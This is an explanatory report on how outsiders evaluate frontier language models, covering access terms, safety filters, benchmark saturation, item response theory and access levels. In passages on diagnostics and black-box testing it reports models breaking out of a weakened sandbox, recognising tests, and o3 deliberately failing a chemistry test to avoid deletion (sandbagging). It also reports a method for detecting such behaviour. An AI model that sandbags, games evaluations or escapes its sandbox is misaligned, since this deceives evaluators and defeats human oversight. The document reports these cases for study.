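# Access and coordination barriers to independent evaluation of frontier language models

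## What an independent evaluation of a frontier model needs

An independent evaluation of an AI model is a test by someone outside the company that built it. Governments, customers and researchers use these evaluations to judge what a model can do, whether it behaves as its developer claims, and how cautiously it should be released. Independent evaluations matter most for frontier language models, the most capable systems of their day, which are also the hardest for outsiders to test.

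### Models, weights and APIs

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and developers charge by the token. Training adjusts the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the continuations are good. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, train it further, and inspect the values it computes on the way to an answer. Outsiders seldom have a copy of the leading models' weights. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba that month, none of which is available for download.

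Customers use these models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The developer decides who may open an account and what each request costs. It can also put other software between the customer and the model. The most important for evaluators is the safety filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

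Filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 block high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, and most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An older, less capable Claude model then answers in Fable's place, which is known as a fallback. The filters are meant to keep dangerous help from the public, but they also interfere with measurement because someone who tests Fable's hacking ability through the ordinary API is partly testing the older model. Developers' own figures often come from different conditions. For instance, Google's cybersecurity scores for its Gemini 4 Carbon model come from runs without guardrails, according to Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding*.

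### From prompt to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the software that runs it is called the harness. For example, a benchmark might consist of 500 mathematics problems, each with a single number as its answer. For each problem, the harness adds instructions about the format of the reply and sends the prompt to the model's API with settings such as how long the model may reason. It then extracts the number from the reply, checks it against the answer key, and records a pass or a fail. The score is the share of problems passed.

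Longer tasks need a more complex harness. If the task is to repair a program, the harness gives the model tools, such as a command line. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time or money. Marking also gets harder. Code either passes its tests or fails them, but a legal memo needs a human or a second model to mark it against a list of criteria.

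A score's sampling error depends largely on the number of tasks. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark asks a model to find 1,829 publicly known software flaws. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. If each flaw counts as one independent task, the standard error of that 8.3-point gap is about 1.2 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it. With only 50 flaws, the standard error would be about 7 points, and chance could easily produce the same gap.

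The harness can affect a score more than sampling error does. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where the player must work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. According to results quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Astra scored 100.0% with a "provider adapter", a harness fitted to the developer's own interface, at a cost of about $4,100. With ARC Prize's standard harness, it scored 70.3% at a cost of about $24,200. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol fell further, from 98.2% to 54.9%. Both kinds of score are legitimate. The adapter score is closer to what a model can do with good equipment, while the standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. Evaluators call the work of getting a model to show its full ability elicitation, and when it is weak, a low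 score may reflect the tester's work more than the model's ability.

### The flagships of December 2026

A flagship model is a developer's most capable model at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. Among the models that the three largest American developers have released, these hold that place in early December 2026:

| Developer | Model | General release | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
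| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Paying customers, with cybersecurity and biology filters |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | None (restricted release on 9 November) | Organisations that pass a verification programme; Claude Enterprise customers through a security product |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | Developers, businesses and consumers |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Paying customers, with tightened cybersecurity limits |

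The two Anthropic rows describe one underlying model under two sets of rules (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has the strong filters and is open to all users, while organisations in security or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Mythos is a restricted release, meaning that only approved customers or testers get the model. Google began with a restricted release of Carbon, giving it to selected cybersecurity defenders in its Fairwind Program on 28 October (Khaleej Times, *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) announced the general release thirteen days later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new frontier model. Astra was still current on 2 December, when OpenAI agreed to keep supplying a SpaceX coding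 tool (Reuters, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

A company's best model may be unreleased. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* (2026). Omni's *Anthropic senarelägger släpp* adds that Anthropic will use the delay to look for safety problems. The strongest Claude model may therefore be unavailable to customers for now, and outsiders can test it only by invitation.

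### Who does the testing

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) sorts evaluations by the evaluator's relationship to the developer. First-party evaluations are done in-house, second-party evaluations are done under contract with the developer, and third-party evaluations involve no such contract. The paper allows for grey areas, and most of the best-known evaluators seem to fall into one.

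The developer's own team has the fullest access to a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, covers the company's assessments of biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. In one internal test, the model had to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. It ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The flaws became public between June and August 2026, and TecAdmin gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 18 May, so its training data probably did not include them. The test looks carefully designed, but OpenAI is the public's only source for the result.

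A developer can also pay outsiders to test its model. In early 2024, Google paid academic, civil society and commercial groups to test Gemini 1.5 Pro. More recently, Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff are to work inside Anthropic as evaluators with employee-like access. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting its products to companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

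METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the most prominent of the nonprofits. Among other things, it tests the length of tasks that models can complete by themselves. METR takes no payment from AI companies but uses their models for free. It has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship" with the companies. It also shares a building with some AI company staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, a British specialist in the safety of engineered systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

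Some evaluators, such as ARC Prize and the research group Epoch AI, own tests. Epoch AI maintains the FrontierMath benchmark and combines results from many tests into a capabilities index. GPT-6.2 Astra is level with Fable 5.2 on that index, according to thezvi. Commercial testers such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI publish rankings that buyers consult and developers advertise. Google's chief executive cited Carbon's score of 59 on the Artificial Analysis index when he introduced the model on 28 October, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon*. Only a small group of security firms had the model at that point, so hardly anyone else could have checked the score.

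The UK and US governments have their own testers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). University groups are at the far end of Longpre and Appel's scale. One example is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which published HELM, a broad public set of language-model tests, in 2022. A university group without a special agreement uses the same API, under the same terms of service, as any other customer.

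### Capability scores and diagnostics

The Mythos 5.2 result on CVE Rediscovery is a capability score, which measures how much of a job a model can do and ranks models against each other. A diagnostic is a test that an evaluator runs to explain or check a model's behaviour or score. Anthropic ran one by placing its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment) and giving them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the original Mythos 5.

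That drop could mean that the newer model respects limits better, or that it more often recognises a test and behaves accordingly. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic uses monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, research into the model's internal workings and external testing. An outsider with an API account could repeat something like the sandbox test but would have none of the internal evidence. Diagnostics therefore tend to require more from a developer than capability scores do.

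### The four requirements

To measure a flagship model, an outside evaluator needs four things at once. The first is access to the model itself, without a weaker model answering in its place, and at the depth the evaluation requires, from inputs and outputs alone to the weights. The second is a test that matches the model's ability. A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 cannot show how much more a model can do, and the 15 hardest challenges in the cybersecurity tests of GPT-6.2 all went unsolved, so they cannot be used to rank the models that failed them. The third is enough money, skilled staff and time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release, but according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. The fourth is freedom to report the result. A contract can limit what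 an evaluator publishes, and even researchers without one face terms of service that may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Longpre and Appel argue that such clauses, read broadly, deter people from looking for flaws. They want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

### How little access there was in 2024

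In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a blog that had just begun to follow the companies' safety practices, reviewed the public record and found that METR did not have standing arrangements to test models before release, contrary to what many people in AI safety believed. METR, under its earlier name ARC Evals, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, and seemed to have had no special access since. Other evaluators, including Apollo Research, appeared to have no better access. The blog at first counted only one recent case of a developer sharing an unreleased model with an outside evaluator. Google DeepMind had shared a model with the UK institute, but the blog judged the sharing minimal. It later added Google's paid testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro, who had several weeks with an early version and could turn its safety filters down or off.

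AI Lab Watch did not accept red-teaming, in which developers invite outside experts to attack their models, as a substitute for testing by an evaluation team. It roughly estimated that a red-teamer spent about ten hours probing a model by hand, while an evaluation team used automated tests that had taken some 10,000 hours to develop. The companies also cited practical difficulties. Anthropic said that its work with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support from its own staff, and its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice. AI Lab Watch conceded that the burden on companies was unclear. The situation has since partly changed, as the UK institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it.

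## What it means for a benchmark to match a model's capability

A benchmark matches a model's capability when the model solves some items and fails others. Item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university tests, makes this idea precise. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from a table of right and wrong answers. In AI evaluation, the test-takers are models and the questions are benchmark items.

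### Ability, difficulty and information

The simplest version of the theory is the Rasch model, which gives the probability that a model with ability θ solves an item of difficulty *b*:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

A model's chance of solving an item depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, *b*. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when θ is one unit higher, and 95% when θ is three units higher. Each one-unit increase in θ relative to *b* multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

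How much one answer reveals about θ depends on *p*, the probability that the answer is correct. If *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the log-likelihood of the answer is *x* ln *p* + (1−*x*) ln(1−*p*). Since *p* rises with θ at the rate *p*(1−*p*), the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ simplifies to *x* − *p*, which has variance *p*(1−*p*). This variance is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely an unknown value can be estimated from an observation. It peaks at 0.25 when *p* = 0.5, which is when θ = *b*, and falls towards zero on both sides as the answer becomes easier to predict.

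The information from independent items adds up. With *n* items of equal difficulty, the standard error of θ is therefore about 1/√(*np*(1−*p*)).

### A worked example

If a benchmark has 100 items whose difficulty equals the model's ability, each item contributes 0.25 units of information, the total is 25, and the standard error of θ is 1/√25 = 0.20. If the same model instead takes 100 items three units below its ability, it solves each one with probability 0.953, each contributes only about 0.045, and the standard error rises to 0.47. An evaluator would need about 553 of these easy items to match the precision of the first 100.

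Items that are too hard cause the same loss. At θ − *b* = −3, the model solves 4.7% of items, and *p*(1−*p*) is again 0.045.

| Distance between θ and *b* | Share solved if items are easy / hard | Information per item | Items needed to equal 100 matched items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% / 27% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% / 12% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 3 | 95.3% / 4.7% | 0.045 | 553 |
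| 5 | 99.3% / 0.7% | 0.007 | about 3,760 |

An easy test measures a model's score more precisely than a matched one, because the standard error of a score is smallest near 0% and 100%, but the score there changes little with ability. If a second model is one unit more able than the first, it scores 73% on the matched items to the first model's 50%, a gap about 3.5 times its standard error. On the easy items, the scores are 98.2% and 95.3%, and that gap is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. Test designers call this a ceiling effect, and its counterpart at the bottom of the scale a floor effect.

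A perfect score gives only a lower bound on ability. A model that solves 100 out of 100 equally difficult items probably has an ability at least 3.5 units above their difficulty (with 95% confidence), and it could be far higher.

Real benchmarks have had mismatches as wide as the one in the example. *Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a more elaborate version of the theory to the results of 12 models on 11 benchmarks. Even the highest item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3.0. Ranking the strong models on all 41,871 items gave a rank correlation of 0.24 with a ranking based on human preferences, while using only the 1,000 most informative items gave 0.90. The models were from 2024 and only a handful were strong, so the exact correlations deserve little weight.

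### Saturation

Evaluators often call a benchmark saturated once the best models have reached its ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires that the top models' scores be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but low, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. This can happen because the items are too hard for every current model or because the test is noisy or faulty.

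Akhtar and colleagues compared the first- and fifth-ranked models on 60 text benchmarks and classed nearly half as saturated. That share is a rough figure because it depends on how they calculated sampling error. They treated a benchmark of *n* items as if it had only √*n*, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. A benchmark of 10,000 items therefore counts as having 100, which makes the top models look more alike than they otherwise would. When they used the full number of items instead, the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five.

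### Why diagnostics suffer too

A diagnostic usually compares a model's behaviour under two conditions. To check for contamination (training on a benchmark's published questions), an evaluator can compare the model's score on those questions with its score on fresh rewrites. Suppose switching to the rewrites has the same effect as lowering the model's ability by half a unit. On items matched to the model's ability, the score falls from 50% to 38%. On items five units below its ability, the score falls from 99.3% to 98.9%, and on items five units above, from 0.7% to 0.4%. Both mismatched drops are less than half a percentage point, so the evaluator would probably see no difference and might wrongly report that the model was uncontaminated.

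Comparisons between models can also mislead. If a weaker model starts at 50% and a flagship at 99.3%, the same 0.5 drop in log-odds lowers the weaker model's score by 12 points and the flagship's by 0.4. The flagship looks more robust only because it started closer to 100%.

Some diagnostics also need items of varied difficulty. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for detecting sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently because it is being tested. The method flags a model whose pattern of answers is improbable for its estimated ability, for example because it fails easy items and passes hard ones. If a model passed every item, there would be no pattern to examine. When a prompt told models to be as cautious as possible on selected parts of a safety benchmark, the method caught at least 80% of these cases, with a false-alarm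 rate of 10%. A model that deliberately hid its behaviour might be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

### Benchmarks as distributions over difficulty

Most benchmarks mix easy and hard items, so how well a benchmark matches a model depends on how many items lie near the model's ability. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution of items along a difficulty scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). The overall score is then the model's success rate averaged over that distribution, so changing the mix of items can reverse the ranking of two models.

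Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks by fitting the Rasch model to test results from language models. For most benchmarks, they ran 12 models of widely varying strength up to 32 times per item. Tasks for AI agents typically require strong commercial models, so they used published results from 15 to 66 such models for those. They then calculated how far the average item would have to move for the items to be evenly spread in difficulty. The distance was at least a tenth of the scale in 10 of the 25 benchmarks, including MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where it was 0.164. An uneven spread is not a flaw if it suits the test's purpose, but it means that the overall score mainly reflects the crowded part of the scale.

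Sun and colleagues also looked for stretches of the difficulty scale with no items. Eight benchmarks had a gap at least a tenth of the scale wide. The widest, 0.217, was in AMC23, which has only 40 problems, but HumanEval, with 164 programming tasks, had one of 0.165. The researchers prove that if a model improves only within such a gap, no number of repeated runs is guaranteed to reveal the improvement. The proof allows for improvements confined to a narrow band of difficulty, whereas under the Rasch model any gain in ability raises the success rate on every item. Gaps are therefore a serious problem only to the extent that real progress is more uneven across difficulty levels than the Rasch model assumes.

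BenchFill fills gaps between the difficulty levels of a benchmark's items. A language model rewrites existing items until their estimated difficulty falls in the middle of a gap, and human experts then check the result. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. Because the new items fall between existing ones in difficulty, BenchFill does not provide harder items for a flagship model that already solves the hardest ones.

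### Choosing items to fit the model

If a benchmark contains enough suitable items, an evaluator can choose items to suit each model. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) did this by adapting a method from computerised exams. They first estimated each item's difficulty from the results of 102 earlier models. The test then gives the new model an item, updates the estimate of its ability, and picks the remaining item that is most informative about a model of that ability. Items usually get harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one.

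Hofmann and colleagues tried this on six benchmarks, using saved versions of six open models from different points in their training. With 50 items per benchmark, they compared adaptive selection with a random choice of items:

| Measure | Random items | Adaptive items |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicting a model's rank on a related benchmark | 15.2 places | 8.8 places |
| Fluctuation between successive saved versions (lower is better) | 19.1 | 6.5 |
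| Correlation between training progress and measured performance | 0.62 | 0.86 |

Part of the improvement comes from the method's scoring, which gives each item its own weight. On the large MMLU benchmark, the method gave more valid and steadier results than random selection while using a fiftieth of the items.

For a flagship model, the main limitation is the supply of hard items. The method assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the 102 earlier models solved. A model stronger than those 102 soon reaches these items, and the method cannot rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regular updates with results from newer models.

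### Searching for items a model passes half the time

When no suitable items exist, an evaluator can try to make them. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes a search for items that the target model passes 50% of the time. The instruction-following items combine a writing request with constraints such as a length limit. The sycophancy items, which test whether the model gives in to a user who is wrong, combine a factual question with persuasive objections. The search tries each combination several times and gives it a reward of 1 − 2|*p̂* − 0.5|, where *p̂* is the observed pass rate. It adds conditions when items are too easy, removes them when items are too hard, and returns more often to components that have worked.

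Wang and colleagues ran the search separately for nine open models and then gave the resulting items to all nine, with 40 attempts per item. Stronger models had received harder items, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for both instruction following and sycophancy. The average predicted pass rate for the intended model was between 35% and 56% for instruction following and between 39% and 54% for sycophancy. The search therefore tends to find items of about the right difficulty, but the results vary a good deal.

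They also tested models outside the original nine. One of them, Falcon-H1R-7B, was above the group's range on instruction following, and adding 49 new items raised its estimated ability from 1.38 to 1.76. The new estimate had a standard error of 0.028, less than a tenth of that change. This standard error is calculated as if the item difficulties were known exactly, so the true uncertainty must be larger.

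None of the models in these experiments had more than 72 billion parameters, and flagship models are harder to measure this way. An evaluator estimates a new item's difficulty from how often the reference models pass it. If a flagship passes an item half the time but all nine reference models always fail it, the evaluator knows only that the item is very hard for the reference models. To put a flagship on a common scale, an evaluator needs other models of nearly the same strength.

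### Testing after saturation

Another approach is to keep the easy items and look at how the model solves them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups, simulates saturation with past results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, the researchers took the items that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. They used newer models' correct solutions to these items to predict the models' ability on the remaining, harder items. Since every solution was correct, the scores could not help with the prediction.

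The best method had a language model compare pairs of solutions, one from a new model and one from an older model of known ability. Across 16 new models, its mean squared error was 0.26, or a typical miss of about half a unit of ability. The baseline's mean squared error was 1.37, but that baseline is easy to beat because it estimates each new model's ability as the average of the previous half-year's models, and new models tend to be better. The method's advantage over the baseline was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

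The method failed badly on the first models in the study that reason at length before answering, which developers released in early 2025. The language-model judge underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units, with a mean squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the other new models. An evaluator who relied on this method to warn of dangerous capabilities would have received false reassurance just when abilities jumped.

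### What access the four methods require

None of these methods needs a model's weights, but they differ in what they need from the model under test and from other models.

| Method | From the model under test | From other models |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty distribution (Sun and colleagues) | A right-or-wrong result for each item | Results for each item from a dozen or more models, often over repeated runs |
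| Adaptive selection (Hofmann and colleagues) | Answers to items sent one after another | Results for each item from many earlier models (102 in the study) |
| Boundary search (Wang and colleagues) | API access with many repeated queries | Reference models that can attempt each new item dozens of times |
| Comparison of solutions (*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*) | Full transcripts, preferably with the model's reasoning | Transcripts and known abilities of earlier models |

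Results for individual items are harder to obtain than overall scores. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which presents a shared repository of evaluation results, describes collecting item-level results as expensive and often a bottleneck for research that uses them.

Full transcripts of closed models are often unavailable because providers withhold the reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the transcripts, prediction error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity. Even so, comparing solutions without reasoning beat the baseline for all six closed models they tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

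### Hard cases for the concept

The Rasch model gives each language model a single ability score, but a model may be strong in one skill and weak in another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a higher score on one kind of test often went with a lower score on the other. Capability tests may be more uniform, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that two models with equal accuracy can solve different kinds of problems. It is therefore safer to say that a test matches a model's ability in a particular skill than its ability overall.

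Items also differ in how well they separate strong models from weak ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the Rasch model's assumption that all items separate them equally well, and rejected it on all eight benchmarks. The usual extension gives each item a discrimination *a*, replaces θ − *b* with *a*(θ − *b*), and changes the information to *a*²*p*(1−*p*). Matching matters more for items with higher discrimination. An item with *a* = 2 carries four times as much information as a Rasch item when its difficulty matches the model's ability, but only about a fifth as much when the two differ by three units.

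The standard errors above also assume the answers are independent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* warns that this is doubtful for some AI benchmarks. In an extreme case, 100 matched items might be ten problems, each in ten near-identical versions. They would carry little more information than ten items, and the standard error would be about 0.63 instead of 0.20.

If an item's answer key is wrong, good models fail the item, and the Rasch model can represent this only as high difficulty. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a version with a separate upper limit on the success rate. For each item, they tested whether the answers fit better if the strongest models approach 100% success or 0%. They used data from 114 models on seven benchmarks. Another language model, rather than a human reviewer, judged that 95% of the 200 most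 suspicious items had wrong labels.

This check needs models that are good enough to solve the item. Land and Bikel acknowledge that a low upper limit can also mean an item is beyond the best current models. For the hardest items, which a flagship test needs most, evaluators cannot tell from the answers alone whether the key is wrong or the problem is very difficult. A pass rate of 50% also doesn't prove that an item is well matched, because a model may pass an ambiguous item half the time by guessing, in which case the item gives almost no information about ability.

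Difficulty also depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% with one of the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses and 54.9% with the other. If one treats each score as a share of equally difficult items, which is only a rough approximation, the change of harness raised the difficulty by about 3.8 units. The benchmark was close to saturated for Sol with the first harness and well matched with the second, so item difficulties estimated with one harness may not hold for another.

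### What saturated tests are still good for

Saturation is not always a defect. Akhtar and colleagues observe that if a benchmark was valid originally, saturation means that models have solved the task. A saturated test might also catch regressions, in which a new version of a model loses an ability that the old one had. For a model three units above 100 items, gaining one unit raises the expected score by 2.9 points, while losing one unit lowers it by 7.2. But for a model six units above the items, the same loss would lower the score by less than half a point. Very easy tests therefore catch large failures, such as a broken tool or a filter that blocks ordinary requests, but miss moderate declines.

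Saturated tests are easier to justify when the question is whether a model has passed a danger threshold. Suppose experts agree that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can reliably complete a certain set of tasks. If the model reliably completes them all, the evaluator knows it needs those safeguards and does not have to measure how much more it can do. The test items should therefore match the threshold, regardless of the model's ability.

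However, to show that a model is still below a threshold, an evaluator needs items near that threshold that the model fails despite good elicitation. Many safety policies also have more than one level, and once a model has saturated the test for one level, that test can't show how close the model is to the next.

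## Kinds of access and what each lets an evaluator find out

How fully an evaluator can draw out a model's abilities depends on the developer's terms of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what an evaluator can do to the model, what information comes with it, and how long the evaluator has. The paper includes the state of the safeguards in the first part, but treating safeguards separately is helpful because a developer can switch off a filter without revealing the model's internals.

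### Information, time and safeguards

The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, is useful to an evaluator. It helps the evaluator judge whether a model failed a dangerous question because it lacked the ability or because it was instructed not to answer. Charnock and colleagues also list details of the training data, the safety measures and the developer's own test results. For test results, the lowest level of disclosure is a bare statement, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At the highest level, the developer hands over full reports and transcripts, which an outsider can check for mistakes.

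How much of this access an evaluator can use depends on time. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build a harness for the model or rerun failed tests, according to Charnock and colleagues. Deeper access generally takes longer to use, so a short test window can make it almost useless.

Safeguards come in two forms, filters and trained refusals. A developer can turn off the filters for a chosen account. Refusals are trained into the model's weights, so removing them requires a different version of the model, which evaluators call "helpful-only". Whether safeguards should be on depends on what is being tested. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, observed in its August 2025 report on third-party assessments that evaluators who attack a model's safeguards need representative safeguards in place. Evaluators measuring the worst the model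 could do need the safeguards off.

### From black box to white box

A language model produces each token in stages. It converts the input into lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation, and ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary. The intermediate numbers are the activations and the final scores are the logits. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

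The software then draws the next token according to these probabilities. The three kinds of access differ in how much of this process the evaluator can see or change.

**Black-box access** covers only a model's input and output text. It is enough for a benchmark score and for most attempts to talk a model out of its refusals. Charnock and colleagues also include the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. That text can reverse an evaluator's interpretation of a score. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test that OpenAI and Apollo Research gave to OpenAI's o3 model, with a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. o3 worked out all the correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted answers that earned a failing score. An evaluator who saw only the final answers would have concluded that the model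 was bad at chemistry.

The main weakness of black-box testing is that evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on which prompts they think of.

**Grey-box access** adds some information or controls, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Suppose a model gives a certain one-token dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only sample needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while one who can read the probabilities finds the rate with a single query. For a longer answer, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, but the result covers only that exact wording. If the model reasons before answering, the result also applies only to that specific reasoning, so the evaluator still needs to do some sampling.

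Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) usually counts as grey-box access too. The evaluator supplies the examples, and the developer can run the training on its own servers. If a little training greatly improves performance, the earlier low score probably understated what the model could do.

With **white-box access**, an evaluator can inspect the whole calculation, reading all the activations and computing gradients, which measure how a small change in any internal number would alter the output. One common technique is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a concept such as "this is a test" from the activations. In another, called steering, the evaluator records activations for pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest replies, takes the average difference, and adds it to the activations while the model runs. Activations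 can also reveal information that a model withholds. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a secret-keeping model that refused to state a gender while its activations carried strong signals for "female".

The table gives the least access with which an evaluator can run each kind of diagnostic.

| Diagnostic | Least access needed | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
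| Benchmark score | Black-box: queries to the model itself and its final answers | Weak elicitation lowers the score |
| Contamination check | Black-box: queries with published questions and fresh rewrites | The rewrites may be harder or easier than the originals |
| Reading of the full reasoning | Black-box queries plus the raw chain of thought, which many providers withhold | The model may leave out what drove its answer |
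| Test without safety filters | Black-box queries with filters off, and a helpful-only version if trained refusals interfere | The result describes the model, not the product on sale |
| Elicitation by fine-tuning | Grey-box: training on the evaluator's own examples | Training may teach an ability as well as reveal one |
| Analysis of internal activations | Grey-box for selected activations, white-box for all of them or for steering | A signal may track something other than the intended concept |
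| Check of training data | A search of the data itself, with no access to the model | A search may miss paraphrased copies |

Several of these diagnostics need little more than black-box access, but ordinary customers still cannot run them. The developer would have to release the model's reasoning or switch off the filters, which it could do without exposing the weights.

### How published frameworks divide access

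Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access that combine access to the model with information about it. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or for releases that depend on the evaluation. They match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. In January 2026 they judged AL2 to be clearly feasible for developers, and wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on any closed model.

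The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, studied the security risks of access. With support from Google, it held workshops for evaluators, developers and security specialists. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the labels AL1 to AL3 and builds an Access–Risk Matrix on them. Each row is a kind of access, such as querying the model or reading its internals, and each column is a harm, such as theft. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary route to the harm, which would be significantly harder to bring about without it.

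The AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a whole company. They run from AAL-1 to AAL-4.

| Level | Main access | Duration | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access to several versions, with reasoning, logits and switchable filters | A few weeks to a few months | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
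| AAL-2 | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training data, staff interviews | Months at least | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
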